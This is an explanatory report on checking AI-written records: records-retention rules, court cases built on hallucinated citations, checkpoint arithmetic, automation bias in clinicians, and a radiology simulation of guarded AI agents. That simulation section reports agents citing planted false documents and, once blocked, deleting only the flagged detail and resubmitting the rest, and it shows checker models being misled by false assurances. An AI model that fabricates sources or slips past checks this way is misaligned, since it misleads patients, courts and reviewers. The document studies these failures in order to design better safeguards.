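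Under the National Archives and Records Administration's *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, whether AI material is a federal record depends mainly on what staff do with it. If an employee has AI summarise a meeting just to refresh her own memory, the summary probably isn't a record. It becomes one if she circulates it or the agency uses it as the official account of the meeting. The agency must then keep it for as long as it would keep the same document written by a person.

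Organisations don't generally have to keep the recording once there are proper minutes. The US guidance lets agencies destroy an "intermediary" record, one used to produce a later record, as soon as the later one exists. The University of Melbourne's *Meeting records* applies a similar rule to recordings, transcripts and AI summaries. But if nobody has produced minutes, staff must keep these materials for as long as they would have kept the minutes, which is permanently for some committees. A team that relies on AI records instead of producing minutes may therefore have to store hours of recordings for decades.

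The US rule requires little, because a record can exist before anyone has checked it. An agency could delete a recording as soon as the AI system finishes its summary, and then have no way to find errors in the summary. It's safer to keep the recording until a person has approved the record. The University of Illinois' *Virtual Artifacts Guide* treats the approved minutes as the official record and recordings as working aids. RIMPA's *Guideline for MS Team Meeting Recordings* (2026), written for records managers, also advises against using recordings or transcripts in place of minutes. The Government of Western Australia's *Artificial intelligence and record keeping* (2026) calls for documenting who is responsible for checking that records are accurate.

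Health authorities focus more on the product. According to the Ontario audit, NHS England told hospitals and clinicians in April 2025 to use only scribes registered as medical devices with the British regulator. The auditor recommended that scribes in Ontario require users to confirm that they have reviewed each note, and the province's purchasing agency agreed to find out whether this was feasible. A confirmation box would at least establish who was responsible, but a busy doctor could tick it without reading the note.

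The law firm Clifford Chance warns in *Generative AI tools in the boardroom* (2026) that a company may have to hand over AI transcripts and summaries, as well as the minutes, in a lawsuit. It advises companies to specify which document is the formal record and delete the AI-generated material used to prepare it. It also warns that a company could lose its right to keep legal advice confidential if a tool automatically sends notes of that advice outside the meeting.

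### How long to keep a recording

A recording is the best evidence of what people said, but it also contains things nobody needed to write down. In the example above, the clinic has no reason to store the husband's remark about his anxiety. Recordings can also reach the wrong people. The Ontario audit describes a hospital where, in September 2024, a former staff member's unapproved AI tool recorded a meeting about patients and automatically sent the notes to current and former staff.

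Deleting the recording immediately protects privacy but leaves the written record as the only evidence. If a mother says a social worker's note misquotes her and the recording is gone, she has only her own account to set against an official document. Keeping only the transcript is a poor compromise, because it contains most of the private information but can't show whether the software transcribed her words correctly.

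A recording is most useful before someone approves the record, so for routine meetings it is best to delete the recording soon after approval. Where the record could affect someone's treatment, income or family, the organisation should keep the recording and limit access to a few people until that person has seen the record and had a fair chance to correct it. If a complaint or lawsuit seems likely, the organisation should not delete the recording and should take legal advice.

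Some conversations are too sensitive to record. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions bars staff from using Microsoft Teams to record or transcribe personnel investigations and meetings with citizens unless they have an approved exception.

### Making an AI-written record trustworthy

Someone who took part in the conversation should check the draft the same day, preferably before the next appointment or meeting. Omissions are hard to notice, so before reading the draft she should write down the few points that the record must contain. She should then check every name, number, date and "not". She should also check that the draft attributes each statement to the right person and doesn't present as definite anything that was uncertain in the conversation. If she is unsure about a statement, she can play that part of the recording.

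Taylor and colleagues had editing data for 960 notes, and doctors had left 14.9% of them unchanged. This may often have been right, since most of the drafts the researchers evaluated had no problems. But if a doctor never edits the drafts, a manager should check a few of her notes against the recordings.

The other party to an agreement should confirm the record too. Suppose the owner of the joinery firm meets a hotel manager, who chooses oak doors and says he might want them by June. The AI summary reads "ash doors, delivery in June". If the owner emails him a corrected summary that afternoon and asks him to confirm the wood and the date, they can settle any misunderstanding before she orders the timber. If he doesn't reply, she should call him.

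The record should state how it was made, for example "Drafted by an AI system from a recording on 3 March, checked and approved by Anna Weber on 4 March". Including the tool's name and version helps the organisation find every record the tool drafted if a fault is discovered later. Important statements should link to their source, such as the time in the recording or the page of a scan. Links to a recording will stop working when the organisation deletes it, so the approver should use them to check the statements before then. After approval, nobody should overwrite the text. Corrections should be added with the date and the name of the person who made them.

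The approved record then belongs in the organisation's filing system, with the other documents about the same customer or patient. A chat history should never be the only copy, because the employee may delete it or leave, or the supplier may close the account. The US National Archives doesn't necessarily consider material stored on an AI platform to have been received by an agency unless staff download it or otherwise capture it for official use. An agency that leaves its only meeting summary in a chat window may therefore have no official record of the meeting.

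## How errors spread, and the automatic checks that stop them

A mistake in a filed record usually spreads, because people and AI systems use old records to write new ones. Suppose the owner of the joinery firm asks an AI system to summarise a supplier's data sheet. According to the sheet, an oak panel meets the fire standard for hotels after a special treatment, but the summary leaves out the treatment. An employee copies the summary into the quotation for the hotel refit. A later AI summary of the project shortens the line to "fire-rated panels" and drops the supplier's name. The hotel's architect cites the quotation in her safety file, and the firm buys and fits untreated panels.

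The mistake gets harder to find or fix at every step. Correcting the summary doesn't correct the quotation, and the shortened version no longer shows where the claim came from. Anyone who doubts the claim will find several documents that support it, although all of them repeat one misreading. Before acting on an important claim, someone should therefore trace it to the original source, in this case the data sheet.

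### An invented precedent in a murder case

Court cases are the best-documented examples, because judges publish what went wrong. Hannah Payne, sentenced in Georgia to life in prison plus 13 years for murder and other crimes, asked for a new trial. According to the Georgia Supreme Court's opinion, *Payne v. State* (Land, 2026), prosecutor Deborah Leslie opposed the request with a brief that cited nonexistent cases, as well as real ones that did not support her argument. The trial court then refused the new trial in an order that Leslie had largely prepared and that included the nonexistent cases. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Georgia Court Order Apparently Included AI-Hallucinated Cases, Copied from Prosecutor's Proposed Order* (2026) links to her 37-page draft and the court's 33-page order.

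Payne appealed, and Leslie's new brief again cited cases that didn't fit her argument. At the hearing in March 2026, the chief justice said that at least five citations in the trial court's order were to nonexistent cases and at least five more were to cases that didn't support the point. Leslie replied that the order had changed since she submitted it. The chief justice pointed out that her own earlier brief also cited the nonexistent cases. ABA Journal's *Prosecutor suspended by state supreme court for artificial intelligence use* reports that she later acknowledged using AI to draft the briefs and the order. Court TV's *Payne appeal sent back to trial court as justices sanction prosecutor* reports that she identified 12 further errors herself.

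In May the court threw out the order, returned the case to the trial court and suspended Leslie from practising before it for six months. Payne still had no valid answer to her request. Looking up each citation before the judge signed the order would have exposed the nonexistent cases.

A California dispute over a dog shows how a false claim can gain authority as it is copied from one document to another. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California Appeals Court Upholds Trial Court Order That Cited Hallucinated Cases* (2026) traces an invented ruling, *Marriage of Twigg*, to the ex-wife's statement to the court. She said she had found it in a Reddit article. Her ex-husband's lawyer then copied it into a draft order, which the court approved. On appeal, the ex-wife's lawyer defended the case as genuine and added invented details about where it had been published. The lawyer later explained that she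 had "mistakenly assumed" someone had already vetted the citation, because it was in the court's official record. It is unclear whether an AI system invented the ruling, but a false citation can spread this way whatever its origin. The ex-husband lost his appeal partly because his own lawyer had not noticed the problem in time.

The French legal researcher Damien Charlotin maintains the most widely used count of such cases, *AI Hallucination Cases*. It stood at 2,334 on 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). With a few exceptions, it includes a case only if a court found or implied that a party had relied on AI-invented material, so it misses every false citation that nobody noticed.

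Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. He credits better AI tools for most of the decline and doesn't consider invented citations a major problem. The recent figures may still rise as he finds more rulings, but his explanation is plausible. Invented citations are the easiest kind of legal error to catch, so a fall in their number is weaker evidence of a fall in errors that are harder to see.

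### A simple checkpoint model

A checkpoint is a point in a workflow where work stops until it passes a check. Suppose a job has 20 steps, each with an independent 2% chance of a serious error. The chance that no step has a serious error is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, so about 33% of such jobs will contain at least one.

Now suppose a check after each step catches 80% of the errors and someone corrects them. The chance of an uncaught error falls to 0.4% per step, and the chance of at least one in the whole job is 1 − 0.996²⁰, or about 8%. The table shows the same calculation for other jobs and checks.

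| Steps in the job | No checks | Checks catch 50% | Checks catch 80% | Checks catch 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 5% | 2% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 33% | 18% | 8% | 2% |
| 100 | 87% | 63% | 33% | 10% |

Longer jobs offset the benefit of checking. An agent that takes 100 steps with good checks is as likely to leave a serious error as one that takes 20 steps with none.

In theory, a single check at the end leaves no more errors than checking each step if it also catches 80% of them, but it creates more rework. If one of the 20 steps goes wrong and every later step depends on it, an immediate check means redoing one step, while a check at the end means redoing between one and 20, or 10.5 on average. The final check may also come too late to stop an email or a payment.

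Errors also become harder to see. A wrong timber price is easy to notice next to the supplier's price list, but not in the total for 40 doors. If the final check caught only 40% of the errors for this reason, the chance of at least one remaining would be about 21% instead of 8%.

The model's weakest assumption is that errors are independent. If an agent misreads the customer's order at step 2, all the later steps may be consistent with each other and still wrong. Checks that compare each step only with the one before will pass them all, so some checks have to compare steps with the original order.

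Few firms will want to check all 20 steps. The most useful places to check are just before anything leaves the firm and just before many figures go into one total or summary.

### Checks that share blind spots

If two checks each miss 20% of errors and their misses are independent, only 4% of errors get past both (0.2 × 0.2). If they miss the same errors, 20% still get through. Most pairs fall in between. For example, if the second check misses half of the errors the first one missed, 10% get through.

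Checks that are too alike can miss the same errors. In a New York trademark case described in Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026), a lawyer ran his brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself. The court found that 14 of the 60 cases he cited didn't exist. If each round had independently missed 20% of invented cases, only 0.8% would have survived all three, so the draft would have needed about 1,750 invented cases for 14 to remain. The rounds must have missed far more than 20% each, or missed mostly the same cases. After the lawyer filed more false citations despite warnings, the judge entered a default judgment against his client.

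A firm can measure how often two checks miss the same errors by planting some. It puts 100 realistic mistakes into copies of old invoices, runs both checks and counts the mistakes that neither catches. If each check misses 20 and only four of those are the same, the checks are almost independent. If 18 are the same, the firm should replace one of them with a different kind of check.

### Fixed rules and totals

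Fixed rules are the cheapest automatic check. A rule can reject an invoice if its number is already in the ledger, its date is in the future or its payee isn't on the supplier list. Checking totals, for example against a supplier's monthly statement, is just as useful.

A rule-based check only catches the errors its author thought of. An international bank account number (IBAN) contains two check digits that let software reject nearly every mistyped number, but they can't show whether a correctly typed number belongs to a fraudster.

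Rules can also show whether an AI system has got worse after an update. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026) describes a marketing assistant that had to pass an automatic test before each release. The test used 59 to 133 sample requests and measured, among other things, how many answers cited evidence when they needed to. In 38 runs, it identified two badly broken versions, both of which would have passed without the evidence rule. The rule checked only whether there was a citation, so it couldn't have caught the false citations in Payne's case.

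Maiorano also compared this test with a language model that judged the answers. Their verdicts agreed only slightly more often than expected by chance (a kappa of 0.13, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The automatic test caught slow responses and requests sent to the wrong part of the system, which don't show in the text of an answer, while the model caught poor content that the test had passed. The comparison covered only 60 cases from one company's system, but it supports combining checks that work differently.

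A small firm can do something similar with a spreadsheet of 50 past jobs and their correct results. It reruns the jobs whenever the supplier changes the model or someone rewrites the instructions, and adds a new rule or test job after each real mistake.

### Comparison with the source

Rules can't establish that a plausible statement is true, so someone or something has to compare it with the source, and this comparison can be quick. In November 2026, the European Court of Human Rights barred a lawyer for two years from representing people before it, after she submitted AI-drafted arguments that cited nonexistent cases and attributed invented paragraphs to real ones. The Irish Times' *Lawyer barred from European court over ‘numerous’ errors in submissions* (2026) reports the court's view that a "cursory" search of its database would have revealed many of the errors.

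Checking whether a real source supports the claim takes longer. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Ninth Circuit on AI Hallucinations* (2026) quotes a US appeals court that distinguishes fabrications, such as nonexistent cases, from inaccuracies, where the AI system misstates a real case. For instance, a system may present a rejected argument as the judges' decision. The court considers inaccuracies more dangerous in the long run because people often have to read the source closely to notice them. It cites a 2024 test in which two specialist legal tools gave invented or unsupported answers to 17% and 33% of questions. Those tools have probably improved since, but the court notes that inaccuracies are still common in newer models that fabricate less.

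The AI system should give an exact quotation and a page number for every important claim. Ordinary software can then search the source for the quotation, which catches invented wording. Someone still has to read the passage to see whether it supports the claim, but they don't have to search the whole document for it.

Corrections need the same check as the original draft. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a Louisiana lawyer whose clerk found invented quotations in a draft Claude had written. The lawyer asked Claude to fix them and filed the result without reading it. The judge found seven quotations that were false or misrepresented.

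### Rules and a second model in a radiology simulation

Many people now ask a second language model to check the first one's work. The most useful recent test of this comes from the Charité, Berlin's university hospital. In October 2026, Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues gave six AI agents paperwork about fictional patients (*Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows*). The agents had to record whether anyone had passed on an urgent finding, prepare notes for meetings where specialists plan cancer treatment, and update the status of follow-up recommendations.

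For 43 of the 48 cases, the researchers made a second version by adding a plausible false statement to one outside document, such as a transfer letter that named the wrong side for a collapsed lung. Each agent worked through all 91 versions at each of three levels of protection, for a total of 1,638 attempts across all agents.

At the lowest level, software checked basics such as whether the agent had permission to act and had the right patient. The next level added 11 fixed rules, such as one requiring any report the agent cited to be current. The highest level also used a language model, Gemma-4-31B, to compare each entry with the documents before the agent could save it. When a check blocked an action, the agent received the reason and could revise the action twice.

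Other software scored the results against answers agreed by three radiologists. An error was serious if it could immediately affect a patient's care.

| Protection | Attempts with a serious error | Blocked actions | Blocked actions that were harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions only | 19.4% | None | – |
| Permissions and rules | 16.7% | 196 | 64% |
| Permissions, rules and a checker model | 13.2% | 595 | 68% |

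In one attempt, a scan showed a blood clot in a patient's lung, but there was no record that anyone had told the treating doctor. A report on the previous day's X-ray noted a phone call about a different, less urgent finding. The agent included that finding in its summary of the scan and marked it as communicated, which could have suggested that the doctor already knew the scan's results. A rule blocked the entry because the report was from another examination. The agent then removed the entry and asked for someone to tell the doctor about the clot.

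The rules and the checker model together reduced serious errors by 6.2 percentage points, or about a third (95% confidence interval 3.0 to 9.5 points). The rules alone accounted for 2.8 of those points, which could be due to chance. The combined reduction is worthwhile but far below the 80% in the checkpoint model. If the checks in that model caught only a third of errors, about 24% of the 20-step jobs would still contain at least one error.

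There were roughly 12 harmless blocks for every attempt that the full protection kept free of serious errors. Half of the rules' harmless blocks came from a single rule, which rejected any statement about status that the other rules could not check. The harmless blocks didn't noticeably reduce the number of tasks the agents completed correctly, because the agents could revise and try again. They would be a much bigger burden if a person had to deal with each one, and that person might soon start approving everything.

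Even with full protection, 17.4% of the attempts with misleading information ended in a serious error. Most of these errors did not happen because agents overlooked documents. Agents opened the altered document in 83% of the attempts that contained one, whether or not a serious error followed, and they cited it as the source for more than half of their seriously wrong statements.

When Eminovic and colleagues replaced the checker model, Gemma, with the larger Claude Sonnet 5.5 for two of the agents, the new checker blocked about half as many actions but didn't reduce serious errors. In 24% of the attempts where a check had correctly blocked something, a serious error still got through, sometimes because the agent removed only the detail that triggered the block and resubmitted the rest.

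The choice of agent mattered more than the checks. With permissions only, Claude Sonnet 5.5 made serious errors in 7.3% of attempts and GLM-5.3 in 27.1%. Another Claude model helped draft the cases, which may have given Sonnet an advantage, but a 20-point gap is a strong reason to compare several agents on one's own work before buying or building checks.

These figures don't predict error rates in a real hospital, because the cases were fictional and text-only, and no independent radiologist checked the software's scoring. A firm can still use them to decide where to put checks. All the serious errors occurred when the agent wrote a document or reported the task as finished, rather than while it was only reading, so the firm should check at those two moments. It should also make the agent stop and ask a person when two sources disagree, for example when an invoice and a delivery note give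 different quantities.

### When the checker is wrong

Many systems use one model to write a draft, a second to criticise it, and a third to revise it. The second model can object to correct work, so the third has to decide whether to accept the objection. *Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?* (Ekekezie, 2026) tested whether the third model can recognise a mistaken objection.

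In one example, a patient's dose had gone from 15 mg to 20 mg six weeks earlier, and the draft proposed 25 mg. The draft also had to name the previous dose, so that the doctor could return to it if the patient had side effects. The right answer was 20 mg, the dose before the proposed change. But the patient's file had a field labelled "Previous Dose: 15mg", and the critic relied on it to reject a correct draft. In other versions, the critic correctly rejected a wrong draft.

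Ekekezie ran six models at various reasoning settings, which control how much text a model generates to work through a problem before answering. The score averaged how often a model upheld correct objections and how often it rejected mistaken ones, so guessing would give 50%. GPT-5.2 scored 15.6% without reasoning, which means it usually sided with whoever was wrong, and 94.2% at its highest setting. Gemini 3 Pro scored above 94% at every setting. The test used only ten basic examples, all about the word "previous", and newer models may do better. But a firm that turns down the reasoning setting to save money could make this kind of review less accurate than guessing.

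The simplest remedy is to avoid words whose meaning depends on who is reading and when. "Return to 20 mg, the dose before this change" is much less ambiguous than "return to the previous dose". If the models still disagree about a dose or a payment, a person should check the source and decide.

A checker can also accept a false assurance. Software engineers often give a language model the results of a tool that scans programs for security flaws. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, altered such results to see whether models would notice. The false notes described a missing safety check as present or an existing one as missing. The models could have disproved either kind of note by reading the program.

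False assurances reduced the share of real flaws that models found by up to 19 percentage points, although some of the 11 set-ups showed no drop. False alarms never significantly reduced accuracy. After a false alarm about a missing check, the models tended to look for the check and find it, but they disputed false assurances much less often. True notes hardly improved accuracy.

Telling the model to treat assurances as claims to verify seemed to work at first, but the benefit disappeared in a second test. A better method was to have the model check each claim in a separate request, then show it which claims turned out to be false. This raised one model's accuracy under false assurances by 12 points. A second model gained about half as much, which could have been chance. The study covered only short pieces of code and models from four Chinese companies, so the size of the effect may differ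 for other work.

The lesson probably applies more widely. If an agent hands over a set of accounts with the note "all totals reconciled with the bank", the checker may skip that check because of the note. It is safer to remove the note, give the checker the accounts and the bank statement, and ask about one total at a time. The checker should point to the line that supports each answer. If possible, it should also come from a different supplier, because models tend to favour their own output, but this helps only so much because models from different suppliers make some of the same errors. The checker should report problems without changing the draft, so that a mistaken objection can't damage correct work.

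### Random sampling and the rule of three

The other checks are meant to catch errors before they do harm, while random sampling estimates how many errors get past them. Someone picks finished items at random, checks them thoroughly against the sources and counts the mistakes.

Finding no mistakes doesn't prove that there are none. If a share *p* of all items is wrong, the chance that *n* random items are all correct is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below *p*, the sample has to be large enough that this chance is at most 5%:

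(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *np* ≈ 3 and *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If 300 random items contain no errors, the error rate is probably below about 3/300, or 1%. With 1,000 items the limit is 0.3%.

If the sample contains one error, the upper limit on the error rate rises to about 4.7/*n*, and with two errors it rises to about 6.3/*n*. One error in 300 items therefore gives an upper limit of about 1.6%.

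Unless the total number of invoices is small, it has little effect on how precisely a sample measures the error rate. A sample of 300 gives about as good an estimate for 300,000 invoices as for 10,000. But an error rate just under 1% would still leave almost 100 wrong invoices among the 10,000, and the firm would not know which ones. Checking 3% of the invoices catches only about 3% of the errors, so sampling can't replace a full check where a single error could do serious harm.

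The calculation also assumes that the reviewer finds every error in the sample. If she misses one in five, 300 clean items support a limit of 1.25% instead of 1%. The sample must also be random, because the most recent 300 invoices, or 300 that the agent marked as difficult, may have a different error rate from the rest. The reviewer can use a spreadsheet to assign each invoice a random number, then check the 300 with the lowest numbers.

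A random sample can also miss a cluster of errors. Suppose the AI system always misreads one supplier's invoices, which make up 20 of 3,000. A random sample of 300 has about a 12% chance of containing none of them. The firm can reduce this risk by also checking a few invoices from every supplier and the first few from any new one.

Most small firms can't check 300 invoices at once, but a firm that checks six each working day will reach 300 in ten weeks. If the supplier changes the model during that time, the count starts again, because the earlier results came from a different system. When the reviewer finds an error, she should work out what caused it and search all the invoices for the same cause, including those already paid.

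## How well human reviewers catch AI errors

Automatic checks miss many plausible errors, so organisations usually also have a person review the output before it takes effect. In experiments, reviewers have caught between about a third and four-fifths of the errors researchers planted. They did best when comparing two things on the same screen was enough to tell whether there was an error.

Reviewers have to overcome automation bias, or too much trust in an automated system. In *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, van Zyl (2026) explains that this bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, someone follows wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it, as when a doctor prescribes penicillin because the software suggests it, although the patient's file lists an allergy. In an error of omission, someone fails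 to act because the system didn't prompt them, as when a doctor overlooks the allergy because no warning appeared.

Researchers first described the problem in aviation, and it affected medicine long before language models. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which clinicians accepted a machine's wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases.

### Faulty replies to patients

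Biro, Handley and colleagues, who also tested the AI scribes described earlier, ran an experiment that resembles everyday office work. They gave 20 primary care doctors 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, which the doctors could edit before "sending" (*Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, 2025).

Four of the drafts contained serious errors. One misspelled the name of a medicine, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and one overlooked urgent signs of a blood clot. The fourth attributed a child's symptoms to a stomach bug when they pointed to diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

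PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal* reports on 20 doctors who reviewed AI-drafted replies to patients, with four errors among them. Each error was missed by at least 13 doctors. The average doctor missed two-thirds of the errors, and only one dealt with all four. Yet 90% of the doctors said afterwards that the drafts were trustworthy.

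Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* also reports that 35% to 45% of the doctors sent the faulty drafts without edits. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least a fifth must have edited the draft but left the error in. A manager therefore can't conclude that staff are checking the facts just because they edit most drafts.

The experiment doesn't show how much of this the AI system caused. No doctors answered the same messages without drafts, so we don't know how many would have missed the child's diabetes on their own. The group was also small and came from one region.

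Still, if the joinery firm's check caught only a third of the errors in its quotations, delegation would stop being worthwhile once a mistake cost about €1,300, rather than the €3,000 in the earlier comparison.

### Wrong suggestions and missing warnings

The best-known experiment on wrong AI advice is a 2023 study of mammograms by Dratsch and colleagues, which Sánchez (2026) reviews in *Augmentation or erosion?*. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale. The researchers chose a suggested rating for each image and presented it as the output of a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

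| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of the ratings wrong when the AI's suggestion was wrong. The drop would probably be smaller in a real hospital. As Sánchez points out, systems in clinical use make far fewer errors than this one did, and no patient's treatment depended on the ratings in this study.

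An AI that fails to flag a problem can also mislead people. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without AI and 39% with it. They may have taken the lack of a prompt to mean there was nothing to find. This study was also small, and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors.

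General training in AI doesn't seem to be enough to protect people from AI errors. In a randomised trial, 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six written cases and could consult a language model's advice. For one group, the researchers planted serious errors in the advice on three cases. That group reasoned less accurately than the group with unaltered advice. Since all the physicians had taken the course, the trial can't show whether it helped.

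People make some of the same mistakes as an AI even without its help, so agreeing with a wrong suggestion isn't always automation bias. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) measured this overlap in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*. Thirteen family doctors in Spain held 260 simulated consultations about hard-to-diagnose conditions. An AI assistant produced suggestions in every consultation, but the doctors could see them in only some.

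When the assistant was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched its suggestion in 55.8% of consultations where the doctor could see the suggestion and 38.8% where they couldn't. Much of the agreement would therefore have happened anyway, and the 17-point difference could be due to chance. The assistant helped overall. Doctors could submit up to three diagnoses, and these included the right one 74.6% of the time with the assistant and 62.3% without it. The company that makes the assistant was involved in the study, so an independent repeat would be useful.

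Automation bias is a reason to design the review well, not to reject AI help. Sánchez reports that in a Swedish breast-screening trial with more than 100,000 women, AI support raised the number of cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the reading workload by 44%.

### When correcting an error takes work

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested whether people report fewer errors when reporting one creates more work. They recruited 2,784 people online to check greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. The researchers chose the figures but presented them as an AI system's output. After three introductory tables, everyone saw four wrong figures and three right ones in random order.

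Half of the participants only had to mark a figure as wrong, while the other half also had to enter the correct one. Those with the extra step missed more errors but rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy was no worse (68%, compared with 66%).

This is a bad trade-off when a missed error does much more harm than a false alarm, as with a payment or a medicine dose. For such tasks, a reviewer should be able to reject an output with one click and leave the correction for later or for someone else.

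The type of error affected how many errors participants caught much more than the extra step did. They caught 82% of spelling-type errors, such as mixed-up digits, and 77% of figures taken from the wrong part of the table. They caught only 31% of figures that broke a rule for validity, such as the rule that a figure must cover the whole company. The rules were at the bottom of every screen, but participants had to understand and apply them to an unfamiliar table.

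Among participants who had answered a survey about AI a week earlier, the more sceptical ones caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures. It may be a good idea to give the review to the colleague who is most sceptical of the tool.

### Why capable people miss errors

Part of the effect in these experiments probably arose because participants had little reason to be careful. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies but not in four others. The evidence was weaker or absent when experts did tasks from their own jobs, while several of the studies that found the bias had used online workers with no stake in the result. But the doctors in Biro and colleagues' experiment were experts doing a familiar job, and when Beck and colleagues offered a bonus to the most accurate tenth of their participants,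 the bonus made no difference.

A more basic problem is that people are bad at finding things that rarely appear. In Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner's *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), volunteers looked for tools in cluttered pictures. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when one in 10 did, and 30% when one in 100 did. Biro and colleagues suspect that the doctors in their study similarly became less watchful because most of the drafts they saw were good.

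As an AI system improves, its reviewers may therefore catch a smaller share of the remaining errors. This doesn't make a better system more dangerous overall. If office reviewers behaved like the volunteers, cutting the system's error rate from 10% to 1% would reduce the error rate after review from 1.6% to 0.3%. But a firm can't assume that a detection rate it measured when the system was poor still applies.

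A well-written draft can also stop people from looking further. A doctor who reads a sensible reply about stomach bugs may stop considering other causes of the child's symptoms. Human advice carries the same risk. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI system or a human expert.

Lack of time makes these problems worse. Beck and colleagues adjusted for differences such as age and attitude to AI, and found that people who spent longer on the task caught more errors.

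The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports that people defer to an AI system more often when its output is harder to verify. This may help explain why AI support works well in breast screening. Sánchez points out that a radiologist can quickly inspect a marked spot on a mammogram, but checking a written diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one.

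### How much editing a draft needs

*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, a Dartmouth College study that Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues presented in July 2026, tried to estimate how much work AI drafts would save clinicians. The researchers collected 146,000 patient messages and clinicians' replies, used nearly all of them as training data, and tested several models on 700 messages.

The researchers compared each draft with a clinician's reply to the same message. A specially trained language model estimated how much of the reply was missing from the draft and how much of the draft the clinician would have to delete. The researchers combined the two estimates into one score, which they treat as the expected reduction in editing work.

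The best commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reduced the estimated editing by 26% when its instructions described the elements of a good reply. Its drafts contained 43% of what the clinicians had written, but the clinicians would have had to delete about 80% of each draft. A much smaller model that the researchers had trained for the task reduced the estimated editing by 25%.

The drafts also left out things clinicians often include, especially questions. The table compares clinicians' replies with drafts from three small models that had no special training or instructions for the task.

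| Content | Clinicians' replies that include it | Drafts that include it |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about symptoms | 36% | 2% |
| Questions about medicines | 30% | 5% |
| A medical assessment | 34% | 89% |
| A treatment plan | 19% | 82% |

In one example from Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, a 32-year-old woman on an acid reflux drug wrote that she constantly felt nauseous. The AI drafted a reply suggesting that the drug might require changes to her diet. The physician replaced this suggestion with a question about whether she could be pregnant. A reviewer who checked the draft only for false statements might not have thought to ask that.

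Many of the differences probably reflect personal style or judgement rather than mistakes, since a reply written by another clinician would have reduced the editing by only 24%. Dartmouth's article says that editing may take longer than writing, but the study didn't time anyone. Tim Burdick, a family doctor on the team, guesses that drafts will help substantially only when doctors have to edit less than 30% of the content.

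Hospitals that already use AI-drafted replies to patients have seen modest results. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found that 75 health workers in New York used 19.4% of the drafts they received. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports a saving of about 20 seconds per reply. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that time savings were inconsistent, although many clinicians felt less burdened.

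A 20-second saving also gives doctors an incentive to skip checks. If it takes 30 seconds to look up a patient's medicines, a doctor who does so only to check the draft loses 10 seconds by using the tool. Before adopting a drafting tool, a clinic should therefore time about 50 replies written with it, including all the checks, and 50 written without it.

### When review protects a bad system

Some critics think mandatory human review can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and argued that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. He also argued that requiring review makes a faulty system look acceptable. An agency can respond to criticism of its software by pointing out that an official makes the final decision.

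Some reviews seem to involve little or no checking. ProPublica reported in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023) that doctors at Cigna, an American health insurer, had used software to reject over 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report and said the software helped it pay doctors faster.

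In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. The operator takes the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the crew lost control. Much of the public discussion focused on the pilots' mistakes, although the automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand in such conditions.

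One reply to Green is that imperfect review is still better than none. Catching a third of dangerous errors prevents harm, and Robodebt got much worse once staff no longer had to gather evidence before raising a debt. Another is that institutions can plan for reviewers' mistakes. Johann Laux argues in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023) that institutions should design oversight assuming that overseers will sometimes fail, for example by having several people decide together.

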